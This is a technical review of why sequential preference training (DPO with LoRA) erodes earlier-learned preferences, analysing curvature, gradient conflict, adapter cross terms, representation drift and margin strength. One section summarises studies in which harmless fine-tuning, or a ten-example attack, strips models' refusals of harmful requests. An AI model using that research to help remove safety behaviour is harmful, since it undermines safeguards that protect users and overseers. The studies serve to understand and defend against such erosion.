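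$$\|F^{1/2}v\|^2=v^\top Fv=\text{average of }(g_i\cdot v)^2 .$$

Estimating $\gamma$ would require $v$ and a set of gradients for responses to the earlier prompts. The estimate would also include the less sensitive directions, but they add little under condition 1. Estimating $\gamma$ for an 8-billion-parameter model therefore looks feasible.

### Slope and curvature in half-learned tasks

The curvature accounts above all start from a well-learned earlier task. Kwapong compared well-learned and half-learned tasks directly, in small image networks trained with plain gradient descent. Three of the setups reached 97–99% accuracy on the earlier task. In the fourth, a small convolutional network reached only 78%. Kwapong took the displacement after 20 steps on the new task and calculated the size of the slope term as a share of the slope and curvature terms together:

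$$\text{slope share}=\frac{|g_1\cdot\delta|}{|g_1\cdot\delta|+|\tfrac12\delta^\top H_1\delta|}.$$

In the "slow" setting each task has its own outputs, and in the "fast" setting all tasks share the same outputs.

| Network | Accuracy on earlier task | Slope share, slow forgetting | Slope share, fast forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 31% | 11% |
| Clothing images | 99% | 35% | 12% |
| Photographs, pretrained features | 97% | 25% | 10% |
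| Photographs, small convolutional network | 78% | 57% | 23% |

Curvature was the larger term for every well-learned task. In the slow setting, the size of the curvature term also correlated strongly with how much the network eventually forgot in those runs (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.87), while the slope term did not. In the half-learned network, the slope term had the higher correlation, at 0.43 against 0.17. The formula uses absolute values, so a slope that reduced the earlier loss would count toward the share in the same way as one that raised it. The figures come from three random seeds and cover only about the first twentieth of training on the new task.

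Kwapong's main subject is the Lie bracket, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Take one gradient step on the earlier loss and then one on the later loss, and compare the endpoint with that of the opposite order. The second step in each sequence uses a gradient that the first step has slightly changed. To leading order, the difference between the endpoints is

$$\eta^2\,(H_2g_1-H_1g_2).$$

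Kwapong estimated the size of the bracket early in training on the new task, using a stored summary of the earlier task and none of its data. For slow forgetting of well-learned tasks, this estimate ranked the runs by eventual forgetting with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for a standard penalty based on parameter movement, taken from elastic weight consolidation. For the half-learned network, the estimate's correlation was −0.12, so it did not usefully predict forgetting.

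The bracket also helps to separate static damage from path bending. Static damage depends on how sharply the earlier loss curves along the new gradient, which the term $H_1g_2$ reflects. Springer and colleagues' coupling term, $H_2g_2$, does not appear in the bracket. In the two-parameter model of path bending, the bracket is zero at the starting point. Kwapong found that the size of $H_1g_2$ alone predicted forgetting about as well as the whole bracket in the well-learned setups. This is consistent with static damage but does not rule out bending, which Kwapong did not measure separately.

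### Which case one epoch of DPO resembles

Bhandari and colleagues gave each stage a single pass through its data, but the DPO loss may have been near a minimum even in HH-RLHF, where margins were modest. A modest margin can be the best fit to noisy labels. If annotators prefer one response 68% of the time, the DPO loss for that comparison is lowest at a margin of 0.75, and further training would not lower it. A pair at the mean helpful margin of 0.731 still has a DPO weight of 0.33, compared with 0.5 before training, but that does not necessarily mean the model had only half learned the preference.

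The size of the earlier gradient at the start of Stage 2 is a better guide, but it depends on which quantity one considers. In the slow setting, the remaining gradient for Kwapong's half-learned task was 94% as long as the new task's, compared with a few percent for the well-learned tasks. In DPO, resetting the reference gives every pair the same starting weight in the diagnostic loss and the Stage 2 loss, so the two gradients should have similar lengths if the two datasets influence the model about equally. In this respect, one epoch of DPO resembles the half-learned network, and ten epochs would too.

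Curvature theories are limited in how well they can explain the measured losses, because their formula, half the curvature times the squared distance, applies to a quantity at its optimum. The earlier DPO loss may have been near its optimum, but the reward margin, which is what fell, was not. A complete account of that fall has to include the slope term, so it still matters whether small batches hid a negative cosine.

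The HH-RLHF results are also some evidence against static damage at a minimum created by Stage 1. Harmlessness training lowered the helpful margin by almost the same amount whether or not helpfulness training came first. If Stage 1 had created a sharp minimum that Stage 2 then left, the margin should have fallen more when helpfulness training came first. This evidence is not decisive, because Meta had already trained the base model to be helpful, which may have created such a minimum before Stage 1.

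The DPO loss is nearly flat for the pairs that the model has learned best, so a moderate displacement hardly raises it. The curvature that a pair contributes through changes in its margin $m$ is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.22 at 0.731 and less than one millionth at 14, the mean harmlessness margin in PKU-SafeRLHF after Stage 1. Ung and colleagues found the most forgetting after sharp minima, and the small effect of Stage 2 on harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF is consistent with this. However, the margin could still fall from 14 to 10 without any visible change in the loss.

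Measuring the earlier margin during Stage 2 would help distinguish these mechanisms. The table gives the share of the final damage expected by the halfway point under each mechanism, assuming a constant learning rate.

| Source of damage | Share of damage at halfway |
|---|---|
| Constant slope | 50% |
| Static curvature, straight path | 25% |
| Static curvature, random path | 50% |
| Bending from exact orthogonality | 6% |

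The random path matters because the displacements in the eight runs grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps. If distance also grows this way within a run, its square grows in proportion to time, so damage from static curvature looks the same as damage from a constant slope. A clearly delayed fall would favour bending, but a steady fall would not distinguish slope from static curvature. Doing so requires Kwapong's calculation for the reward margin, which uses one gradient and one Hessian–vector product at the Stage 1 checkpoint, both taken along the displacement that Stage 2 produced.

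## Drift of shared parameters and internal representations

Parameter drift is the untargeted movement of parameters that the earlier objective relies on. Drift alone explains little, because Stage 2 moves nearly every trainable parameter and any preference loss could be called drift after the fact. A testable explanation must specify which parameters moved and how the earlier objective uses them. If it is correct, undoing that movement while keeping the rest of Stage 2 should restore the earlier preference, and undoing an equally large movement elsewhere should not.

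Drift can operate together with slope and curvature, which determine how much a parameter displacement harms the earlier objective, regardless of what caused the displacement. An account of drift identifies which part of the displacement causes the harm and explains why training produced it. This account is an alternative to direct gradient opposition only if the later gradient has, on average, no component that opposes the earlier objective.

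### Cross terms in a LoRA adapter

When Stage 2 resumes from the Stage 1 adapter, both objectives share the matrices $A$ and $B$, and the model uses only their product. If Stage 2 changes them by $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$, the product changes by

$$(B+\Delta B)(A+\Delta A)-BA \;=\; B\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,A+\Delta B\,\Delta A .$$

$A$ picks out features of the layer's input, and $B$ determines what the layer adds to its output for each of them. The term $B\,\Delta A$ changes which input features produce the outputs that Stage 1 learned, while $\Delta B\,A$ changes the outputs produced by the features that Stage 1 used. Both terms multiply a Stage 2 change by a matrix from the end of Stage 1, so the effect of a given update depends on the parameters Stage 1 produced.

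Suppose the adapter matrices are single numbers, $B=2$ and $A=1$, and Stage 2 adds $(-0.4, +0.8)$ to $(B, A)$. The update is orthogonal to the adapter, since their inner product is $2\times(-0.4)+1\times 0.8=0$, but the product $BA$ rises from 2 to $1.6\times1.8=2.88$. The terms $B\,\Delta A$, $\Delta B\,A$ and $\Delta B\,\Delta A$ contribute 1.6, −0.4 and −0.32 to this change. The reverse update, $(+0.4,-0.8)$, is also orthogonal to the adapter and lowers the product to 0.48. A move from $(2,1)$ to $(1,2)$ leaves the product at 2, although the angle between the adapter and the displacement is 108 degrees, which looks like a partial reversal. Bhandari and colleagues report adapter angles of this kind, so angles near 90 degrees do not show that Stage 2 left the Stage 1 weights alone.

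A gradient cosine would have detected most of the change in this example. The gradient of the product with respect to $(B,A)$ is $(A,B)=(1,2)$, and its inner product with the first update is 1.2. For an update orthogonal to the gradient, such as $(0.4,-0.2)$, the first two terms cancel and only $\Delta B\,\Delta A=-0.08$ remains. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) shows that, in general, a LoRA update can leave the space of first-order changes only through the $\Delta B\,\Delta A$ term. This term is curvature that comes from the adapter's design, and it would exist even if the loss were linear in the weights.

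The term $\Delta B\,\Delta A$ grows with the square of the update's length, while the other two terms grow in proportion to it. It was more than 10,000 times smaller than the other two in *Bi-LoRA* (2025), but that paper studies a training method that adds only tiny perturbations to the adapter. For a rough estimate in HH-RLHF, suppose that each stage moved the adapter by 4.5, split evenly between $A$ and $B$. Then $B$ after Stage 1, $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$ each have a length of about 3.2, whereas $A$ has a length of about 48.9 because of its random starting values. Multiplying these lengths makes $\Delta B\,A$ about 15 times as large as each of the other terms. Most of Stage 2's change to the weights would then be new outputs for features that $A$ already picked out.

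Whether a change in the product $BA$ harms the earlier objective depends on the inputs the adapter receives. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025), which is about merging separately trained adapters, expresses the disturbance to a first task as $B_2A_2$ applied to that task's features. The disturbance is zero if $A_2$ maps those features to zero. The same reasoning applies to a shared adapter, with the change in $BA$ in place of $B_2A_2$.

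Wang, Su and Ma (2026), in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, measured this disturbance in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, which they trained to classify encyclopedia entries and then Amazon reviews. They stored the main directions of the first task's input features and removed the components of $A$'s gradient along them. At the end of the second task, the response of the weight change to those directions was still 19.12% of the change's total size. Removing those components from every actual step of $A$ left 16.44%, because $B$ could still change. Freezing $B$ but projecting only the gradient left 15.33%, because Adam's rescaling can reintroduce the removed components. Freezing $B$ and constraining the actual steps of $A$ cut the response to 0.005%.

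The combined restriction, which eliminated almost all of the measured disturbance, reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks by about two-thirds, from 2.47 to 0.86 percentage points, over sequences of four tasks. Some of that benefit may come from weaker learning, since the restricted adapter learned each new task slightly less well. The remaining forgetting presumably involves features that Wang, Su and Ma did not store, or changes elsewhere in the network.

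### Erased and unexpressed preferences

Each layer of a language model takes as input a hidden state, a list of numbers computed by earlier layers. In representation drift, Stage 2 changes how the earlier layers compute the hidden state, so a later layer can produce the wrong result even if its own parameters haven't changed.

Suppose that chosen responses have the hidden state $(1,0)$ and rejected ones $(-1,0)$, and that a later layer scores each response by its first coordinate, so the margin between them is 2. If Stage 2 rotates both states by 60 degrees, they become $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$, and the margin falls to 1. The states still encode the full preference, since a layer that scored them along the rotated direction would again give a margin of 2, but the existing layer leaves part of it unexpressed. If Stage 2 instead moved both states to $(0,0)$, no later layer could distinguish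 the responses, and the preference would be erased at that point in the network.

Reward margins and accuracy measure only the output, so they can't separate these two cases. Researchers can separate them by fitting a probe, a simple classifier, to the model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though not that the model uses it. Researchers can also intervene on the model and see whether the old behaviour returns.

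### Spurious forgetting

The best-known evidence that a model can retain abilities it appears to have lost comes from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new people. To check whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and 96% when they retrained it from the end of training on the new people. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the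 model must have kept them.

They call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular kind of task. Their theory of how this happens involves orthogonal updates. If a layer has weights $W$ and its update satisfies $W^\top\Delta W=0$, the change in the layer's output, $\Delta W x$, is orthogonal to every output the old layer could produce. For example, if a layer's outputs all lie along $(1,0)$ and the update adds a component along $(0,1)$, the first coordinate stays the same, but a later layer that adds the two coordinates gets a different result.

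This clearly illustrates how orthogonal updates can cause harm, but it does not match the timing of the collapse. Zheng and colleagues found that during the first 150 steps, the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions and the weights moved within nearly the same space as they had for the first task. The near-orthogonal updates came afterwards, mainly in the bottom layers. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can retain what it seems to have forgotten, but the initial drop in performance appears to come from opposing gradients.

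They also froze particular parameters, which is closer to a test of drift. Freezing the bottom layers during the second task raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned the new people almost perfectly. So changes in the bottom layers contributed to the forgetting, but most of the original accuracy was still lost when those layers were frozen.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how new training can hide many old facts at once. In their simplified model, each fact has a key

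$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i ,$$

where all facts share the direction $\mu$, and $e_i$ is specific to one fact. A gradient step on a new fact also moves the hidden states of facts with similar keys. Because the specific parts are nearly orthogonal, the hidden state $h$ of every old fact moves at roughly the same rate,

$$\dot h\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta ,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, these errors agree, and every old hidden state shifts towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to each other, so the shift hides them without erasing them. Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact accumulate more slowly and do erase them.

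Palit and colleagues then tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Training the model on new facts reduced its recall of facts it had learned earlier. When they removed the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, the model could recall most of the old facts again. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This experiment meets the standard for drift set out above because it isolates a specific part of the parameter change and includes a control of equal size. However, the result comes from one small model and concerns facts rather than preferences.

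A shift of this kind might not affect a preference. If it raises the probability of the same tokens in every response, the effect cancels from the margin unless chosen and rejected responses differ in how often they contain those tokens. They might differ in HH-RLHF if harmlessness training favours refusals and helpful responses rarely contain them. A shared shift would also explain why the helpful margin fell by similar amounts with and without earlier helpfulness training. But the shift can't have been the same for every pair, because the margin fell much more for the most confident pairs than for the least confident ones.

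### Slow drift from accumulated noise

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of drift without opposing gradients. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six equivalent ways, then continued training them on sequences that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the other three. But when one of these appeared in the context, the models still treated it as equivalent to the expansions that remained, and its hidden state stayed nearly the same as theirs. The models stopped treating them as equivalent only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

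Luo and colleagues propose that the average gradient neither damages nor protects the old representations, and that random variation between batches gradually degrades them. Changing the learning rate $\eta$ can test this. With Adam, the distance after $t$ steps is proportional to $\eta t$ if the steps all go the same way, and to $\eta\sqrt t$ if their directions are random. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make an effect appear three times sooner if a consistent gradient causes it, and nine times sooner if noise does. The timing of the change in the models' output matched the prediction for a consistent gradient, while the timing of the loss of the representations matched the prediction for noise.

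In another test, they modified the loss to ignore wrong tokens the model had already made sufficiently unlikely. This largely removed the average push against the deleted expansions but left the variation between batches, and the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. A penalty that pulled the parameters back towards their pretrained values could prevent the decay altogether. They saw a similar sequence in a model that had learned English and French and was then trained on English alone. Its French output disappeared well before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated later.

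Noise with no average slope causes damage through curvature and higher-order effects, so this is also an example of static curvature along a random path. The displacements in the eight DPO runs are consistent with such a path. But slow erosion probably doesn't explain the losses in HH-RLHF, where Stage 2 lasted only 281 steps. In the grammar models, the output changed long before noise had damaged the representations. That damage could take a very different number of steps in an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Repeating a run at two or three learning rates would show which scaling its preference loss follows.

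### Refusals lost after harmless fine-tuning

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is closer to a preference, and the model can lose it when developers fine-tune it on entirely harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, these models complied with 60% to 86% of those requests.

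Guo and colleagues compared random examples with examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety. The low-conflict examples led to compliance rates of 53–71%, against 63–83% for random ones, and did less damage in five of six comparisons. They conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not necessary for it. The effect on severity has some support, since avoiding conflict lowered compliance by as much as 29 points. The claim that conflict is unnecessary is less certain, because the examples were only relatively low in conflict and may still have conflicted with safety to some extent.

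They argue that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal. When they decoded the hidden states layer by layer, the signal for refusal still rose in the later layers, but the signal for compliance had become stronger. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state after the final layer with the safe model's while it processed harmful requests. This recovered 96.9% of the refusal margin, which measures how much the model favors refusal tokens over compliance tokens at the start of its answer.

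That near-complete recovery doesn't show that the damage is in the final layer, because the result would be similar if the damage had begun in the first layer and passed upwards. Hardly anything happens between the final hidden state and the output, so replacing that state replaces almost everything the output depends on. There is some reason to think the damage can begin early. Zheng and colleagues used ten examples to undo Llama 2's refusals, and when they froze the bottom six layers beforehand, the rate of successful attacks fell from 99.8% to 1.2%. Restoring only the final layer's weights would better test whether the damage is there.

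Recovery was also quick. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero after the 100-example fine-tune, and 50 were enough after a fine-tune on 5,000 examples. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model to recognise harmful requests in general, so this supports the view that the recognition had survived. But they might have taught the model to refuse almost everything unusual, and the paper does not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" also lowered compliance, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model. This is weaker evidence, since almost any language model will continue an apology as a refusal.

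In a larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. They read the hidden state at the end of the user's request and at the last token before the answer begins. The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained after fine-tuning.

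| Place and type of probe | Refusals weakened | Refusals held |
|---|---|---|
| End of request, original probe | 103% | 101% |
| Just before the answer, original probe | 38% | 87% |
| Just before the answer, refitted probe | 67% | 95% |

At the end of the request, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was intact, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, and they had moved furthest in the models whose refusals weakened most. A probe refitted to the fine-tuned model recovered about half of the missing separation there, so Stage 2 had partly rearranged the information and partly reduced it. "Unexpressed" therefore describes the distinction fairly in the model as a whole, but only partly just before the answer.

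The drift began before the final layer, and in five of the eight models, Cao and colleagues could see it by the middle of the network. The separation at the end of the request fell to 84% when they tested models with weakened refusals on requests from unfamiliar sources. They did not test whether the drift just before the answer causes compliance or merely accompanies it.

Other researchers emphasise damage to the representations themselves. *RefusalGuard* (2026) attributes weaker refusals to drift and geometric distortion of safety-relevant representations. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction in hidden space that governs refusal drifts during ordinary instruction tuning, most of all early on. Models may still recognise harmful requests despite these changes. When Cao and colleagues measured the directions for harmfulness and refusal separately, the models with weakened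 refusals kept 101% of the separation along the harmfulness direction but only 43% along the refusal direction.

These refusal experiments are evidence about sequential DPO only by analogy, because the later stage in all of them was supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues did test one model that had learned to refuse through DPO, and its compliance still rose from zero to 67% after supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples. This makes it less likely that training an objective with DPO protects it from later training, but the experiment did not test DPO as the later stage.

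Their main results also come from full fine-tuning harsh enough to lower the Llama models' MMLU scores by 14 to 16 points. With LoRA, the early damage was much smaller. After 100 examples, the extra-safe Llama models complied with 11% and 25% of harmful requests, and the Qwen models with less than 3%. After 5,000 examples, these rates rose to 31–59% for Llama and 17–21% for Qwen. LoRA seems to delay this kind of damage rather than prevent it. Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals in many LoRA models after 200 steps, fewer than the 281 steps in HH-RLHF.

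### Whether safety training leads to flat or sharp regions

Guo and colleagues also measured curvature, and their results seem to contradict the link between safety and sharpness that Ung and colleagues reported. Safety training reduced their curvature measure by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Later harmless fine-tuning raised it again in the last layers, by a factor of 11.2 in the final one.

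Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of an empirical Fisher matrix, which averages the squared gradients of the log-probability of fixed refusal answers. These gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident in those answers, even if its sensitivity to parameter changes stays the same. For example, if a refusal depends on a single score and has probability $p$, the squared gradient with respect to that score is $(1-p)^2$, while the true curvature of the loss is $p(1-p)$.

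| Probability of refusal | Squared gradient | Curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

The first measure falls by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of about 5, so much of the flattening that Guo and colleagues report could reflect a better fit to the refusals. The later rise in the final layers is harder to explain by a change in fit, because a worse fit would tend to raise the measure in every layer, and the measure kept falling in the middle layers.

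Ung and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian to compare different tasks, each after its own training. Guo and colleagues compared one task before and after training, separately for each weight matrix. Their numbers are not comparable, but their findings are compatible, because the safety loss could become flatter after training and still be sharper than the loss on a capability task. Springer and colleagues make a claim about a third property, the concentration of sensitivity in a few directions, which the evidence supports. Before the extra safety training, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for safety, compared with 27% for science questions. A model's safety loss can therefore be fairly flat in most directions, and the model can still stop refusing after a small parameter change along one of the few sensitive ones.

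## Imbalance in the strength of preference signals

The harm that a parameter change does also depends on how strong the earlier preference was. Bhandari and colleagues count signal imbalance among the likely causes of their preference losses, arguing that Stage 2 weakens weak preferences but not strong ones. Their main example is harmlessness, which had a margin of 14.071 after Stage 1 in PKU-SafeRLHF and held up in Stage 2. In HH-RLHF, its margin was 0.925 and it weakened. But "strength" can refer to several quantities, and not all of them can have an effect when a model is trained on the objectives one after the other.

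### Four meanings of signal strength

A preference signal can be strong because the chosen responses are easy to tell from the rejected ones. If nearly every chosen response is a refusal and nearly every rejected one complies, a single feature separates the two groups and the labels rarely contradict each other. "Strong" can also mean that the data produce large gradients, or that training includes many pairs or optimiser steps. It can also refer to the margin between chosen and rejected responses after training, which is a result of training rather than a property of the data.

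Researchers sometimes infer one of these from another. For instance, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between implicit rewards to measure how hard the two responses in a pair are to tell apart. This is reasonable within one dataset but riskier across datasets, because the gap also depends on $\beta$, the amount of training and the length of the responses.

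The two harmlessness margins differ by a factor of 15. The amount of training can't explain this difference, because both runs used the same training settings and about the same number of pairs. Relative preference accuracy after Stage 1 was 67.0% in HH-RLHF and 95.6% in PKU-SafeRLHF, so the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs were evidently much easier for the model to tell apart.

Gradient length probably matters least here. When two objectives share a batch, the longer gradient dominates their sum, but a Stage 2 batch contains only one objective. Adam also rescales gradients, so multiplying every Stage 2 gradient by ten would barely change the steps. The measurements fit this. In the four runs with 281 Stage 2 steps, the later objective's margin rose by between 0.791 and 11.866, yet the adapter moved 9.1% to 9.3% of its length in all four.

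Evidence from other settings suggests that gradient length matters. In *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, Bell and Lawrence (2021) trained small networks on 30 random pairs of image classification tasks and recorded the largest entry in the new task's first gradient. Its correlation with the later rise in the old task's loss was 0.87 for artificial stripe patterns, 0.83 for handwritten digits, and 0.67 for a larger network trained on photographs. The size of the old task's own gradient did not predict this rise. However, they used plain gradient descent, in which a longer gradient means a longer step. A large first gradient may also indicate that the network's existing answers are wrong for the new task, which is a form of conflict. In sequential DPO, the reset reference gives every Stage 2 pair the same starting weight, however wrongly the model ordered it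 before, so the first gradient contains less information about this conflict.

### How response length inflates a margin

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) writes the reward margin out accordingly:

$$m=\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} d^{\,w}_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l} d^{\,l}_t\right],$$

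where $d_t$ is the change in one token's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses.

Suppose training raises each chosen token's log-probability by 0.02 and lowers each rejected token's by 0.02. With $\beta=0.3$, a pair of 50-token responses has a margin of $0.3\times(1+1)=0.6$. A pair of 500-token responses has a margin of 6, although the preference per token is the same. Unequal lengths can also produce a margin when there is no preference per token. If every token in both responses gains 0.01, a chosen response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 100 have a margin of $0.3\times(4-1)=0.9$.

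Averaging over tokens removes this effect. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes DPO training that uses the mean log-ratio for this reason, with $\beta$ set to 5. Margins from such a run are not comparable with those from standard DPO.

In the paper by Bhandari and colleagues, the main text defines the reward margin with the log-probability of the whole sequence, but an appendix describes the evaluation as using the mean per token. Because the reference is fixed, a reward margin based on means would change by exactly 0.3 times the change in the policy margin. For harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, the policy margin rose by 0.080 in Stage 2, so the reward margin would have risen by 0.024. The reported rise was 2.859, so the reward margins must be sums, which means length affects them.

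Length may therefore account for part of the gap between 14.071 and 0.925, but probably not most of it. Making both responses in a pair longer enlarges the margin without changing its sign, so it would not raise accuracy from 67.0% to 95.6%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also cites earlier measurements in which the implicit reward of standard DPO correlated only weakly with length on preference data like the training data. The correlation was substantial on responses the trained model wrote itself, but Bhandari and colleagues did not test such responses.

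### The weight of a pair

To see how quickly DPO's push on a pair fades as the model learns it, let $h$ be the gap in log-ratios between the chosen and rejected responses, so that the margin is $m=\beta h$ and the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$, and the chain rule contributes a factor of $\beta$:

$$\nabla\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h)\big]=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

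Rafailov and colleagues derived this gradient. The bracket gives its direction, and $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. The table shows the weight at $\beta=0.3$ for an untrained pair and for the two mean harmlessness margins. The last column shows how far $h$ would have to fall to bring the margin back to zero.

| Reward margin | $\sigma(-m)$ | Weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | Fall in $h$ that cancels the margin |
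|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.925 | 0.28 | 0.085 | 3.1 |
| 14.071 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000002 | 47 |

How far a margin can grow depends on how consistent the labels are. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, average the gradient over an uncertain label. If $p$ is the probability that an annotator prefers a given response, the expected push towards it is proportional to $p-\sigma(m)$. It vanishes when

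$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 72% agreement the push stops at a margin of 0.94, close to the harmlessness margin in HH-RLHF. With 95% agreement it stops at 2.9, and with perfect agreement it never stops completely.

But a pair's own gradient becomes so weak as its margin grows that a margin of 14 needs a further explanation. If a pair learned only from its own gradient, at a constant learning rate, reaching 14.071 would take about 530,000 times as long as reaching 0.925. Both runs had 281 steps, so the well-learned pairs must have gained from other pairs' updates. About 4.4% of the held-out pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF still had a margin of zero or less after Stage 1, and each such pair has a $\sigma(-m)$ of at least 0.5. If the training pairs were similar, these pairs alone would keep the average $\sigma(-m)$ near 0.022, about 28,000 times the value at the mean margin. When hard and easy pairs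 share a feature, such as refusal, every update for the hard pairs also raises the margins of the easy ones. Adam's rescaling also helps, since it keeps the steps from shrinking in proportion to the gradient.

The model's preference on a well-learned pair can therefore still change after saturation. Saturation reduces only the gradient from that pair's own loss, and Stage 2 doesn't include that loss.

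### The margin as a buffer

A large margin protects a preference because only a large change can cancel it. To remove a margin of 0.925, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must fall by a factor of about 22, compared with about $2\times10^{20}$ for a margin of 14.071.

If Stage 2 lowered every margin by 0.5, accuracy on harmlessness would fall from 67% to 58% in HH-RLHF, but only from 95.6% to 95.0% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The drop is larger in HH-RLHF because many of its pairs have margins just above zero. These estimates assume that the margins in each dataset follow a bell curve with the reported mean and a spread chosen to match the reported accuracy.

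A strong later objective can also outweigh a weak earlier one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Stage 2 harmlessness training raised the harmlessness margin by 11.866. If 5% of such a change carried over to the helpfulness pairs with the opposite sign, it would lower their margin by 0.59, nearly the entire helpfulness margin of 0.622. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness gained only 0.791, so the same percentage would lower the harmlessness margin by only 0.04.

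Bhandari and colleagues rely on PKU-SafeRLHF as their example, but it does not test the buffer, because later helpfulness training raised the harmlessness margin by 2.859. A buffer can explain why a margin survives opposing training, but not why it grows. Helpfulness training also raised the harmlessness margin when it came first, from zero to 1.318. A much weaker harmlessness preference would therefore probably have survived in this dataset too.

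HelpSteer2 offers a better test. After Stage 1, the margin was 4.048 for verbosity and 0.925 for coherence. Stage 2 lowered these margins by similar amounts, 0.273 and 0.205, so verbosity lost 7% of its margin and coherence lost 22%, as the buffer account predicts. But accuracy for verbosity fell by 6.0 points, while the bell-curve calculation predicts a fall of less than 2. Accuracy for coherence fell by 9.0 points. The changes in margin must have varied a lot from pair to pair, and a large mean margin does not protect pairs whose own margins are close to zero.

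### Strength cannot create an interaction

As an explanation of preference loss, signal imbalance amounts to the following argument:

1. A weak earlier objective leaves a small margin.
2. Stage 2 changes the margins of the earlier pairs.
3. A stronger later objective changes them more.
4. So a strong later objective can cancel a weak earlier one.

Premise 1 is sound. Premise 2 is true in the measured runs, but strength doesn't explain it. Suppose the earlier loss depends only on a parameter $a$, and the later loss is $(b-2)^2$. Multiplying the later loss by 100 makes its gradient 100 times as large, but training on it still doesn't change $a$. In general, if one unit of later training changes the earlier margin by $c$, then $s$ units change it by about $cs$, which is zero when $c$ is zero. Imbalance can magnify one objective's effect on the other, but something else has to produce that effect.

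Here "zero" must mean no effect anywhere along the path, because curvature can link two objectives even where their gradients are orthogonal. Near-orthogonal gradients are therefore compatible with signal imbalance if curvature, shared parameters or a small undetected slope links the two objectives.

The eight runs provide a rough check of Premise 3. The table shows the margin the later objective gained in Stage 2 divided by the margin the earlier objective had at the start. A high ratio means a strong later objective and a weak earlier one.

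| Dataset, earlier → later objective | Later gain ÷ earlier margin | Change in earlier margin | Change in earlier accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless → helpful | 0.86 | −24% | −5.6 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful → harmless | 1.3 | −69% | −10.7 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity → coherence | 0.25 | −7% | −6.0 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence → verbosity | 4.5 | −22% | −9.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless → helpful | 0.06 | +20% | +0.3 |
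| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful → harmless | 19 | +98% | −9.9 |
| UltraFeedback, instructions → honesty | 0.74 | +84% | +2.7 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty → instructions | 1.8 | +146% | +1.7 |

The ratio predicts little across datasets. UltraFeedback had a gain at a ratio of 1.8, while HH-RLHF had a heavy loss at 1.3, so the relationship between the two objectives seems to determine the direction of the change. But within each dataset, the order with the higher ratio had both the larger percentage change and the worse result for accuracy in all four cases, as one would expect if imbalance magnifies an existing effect.

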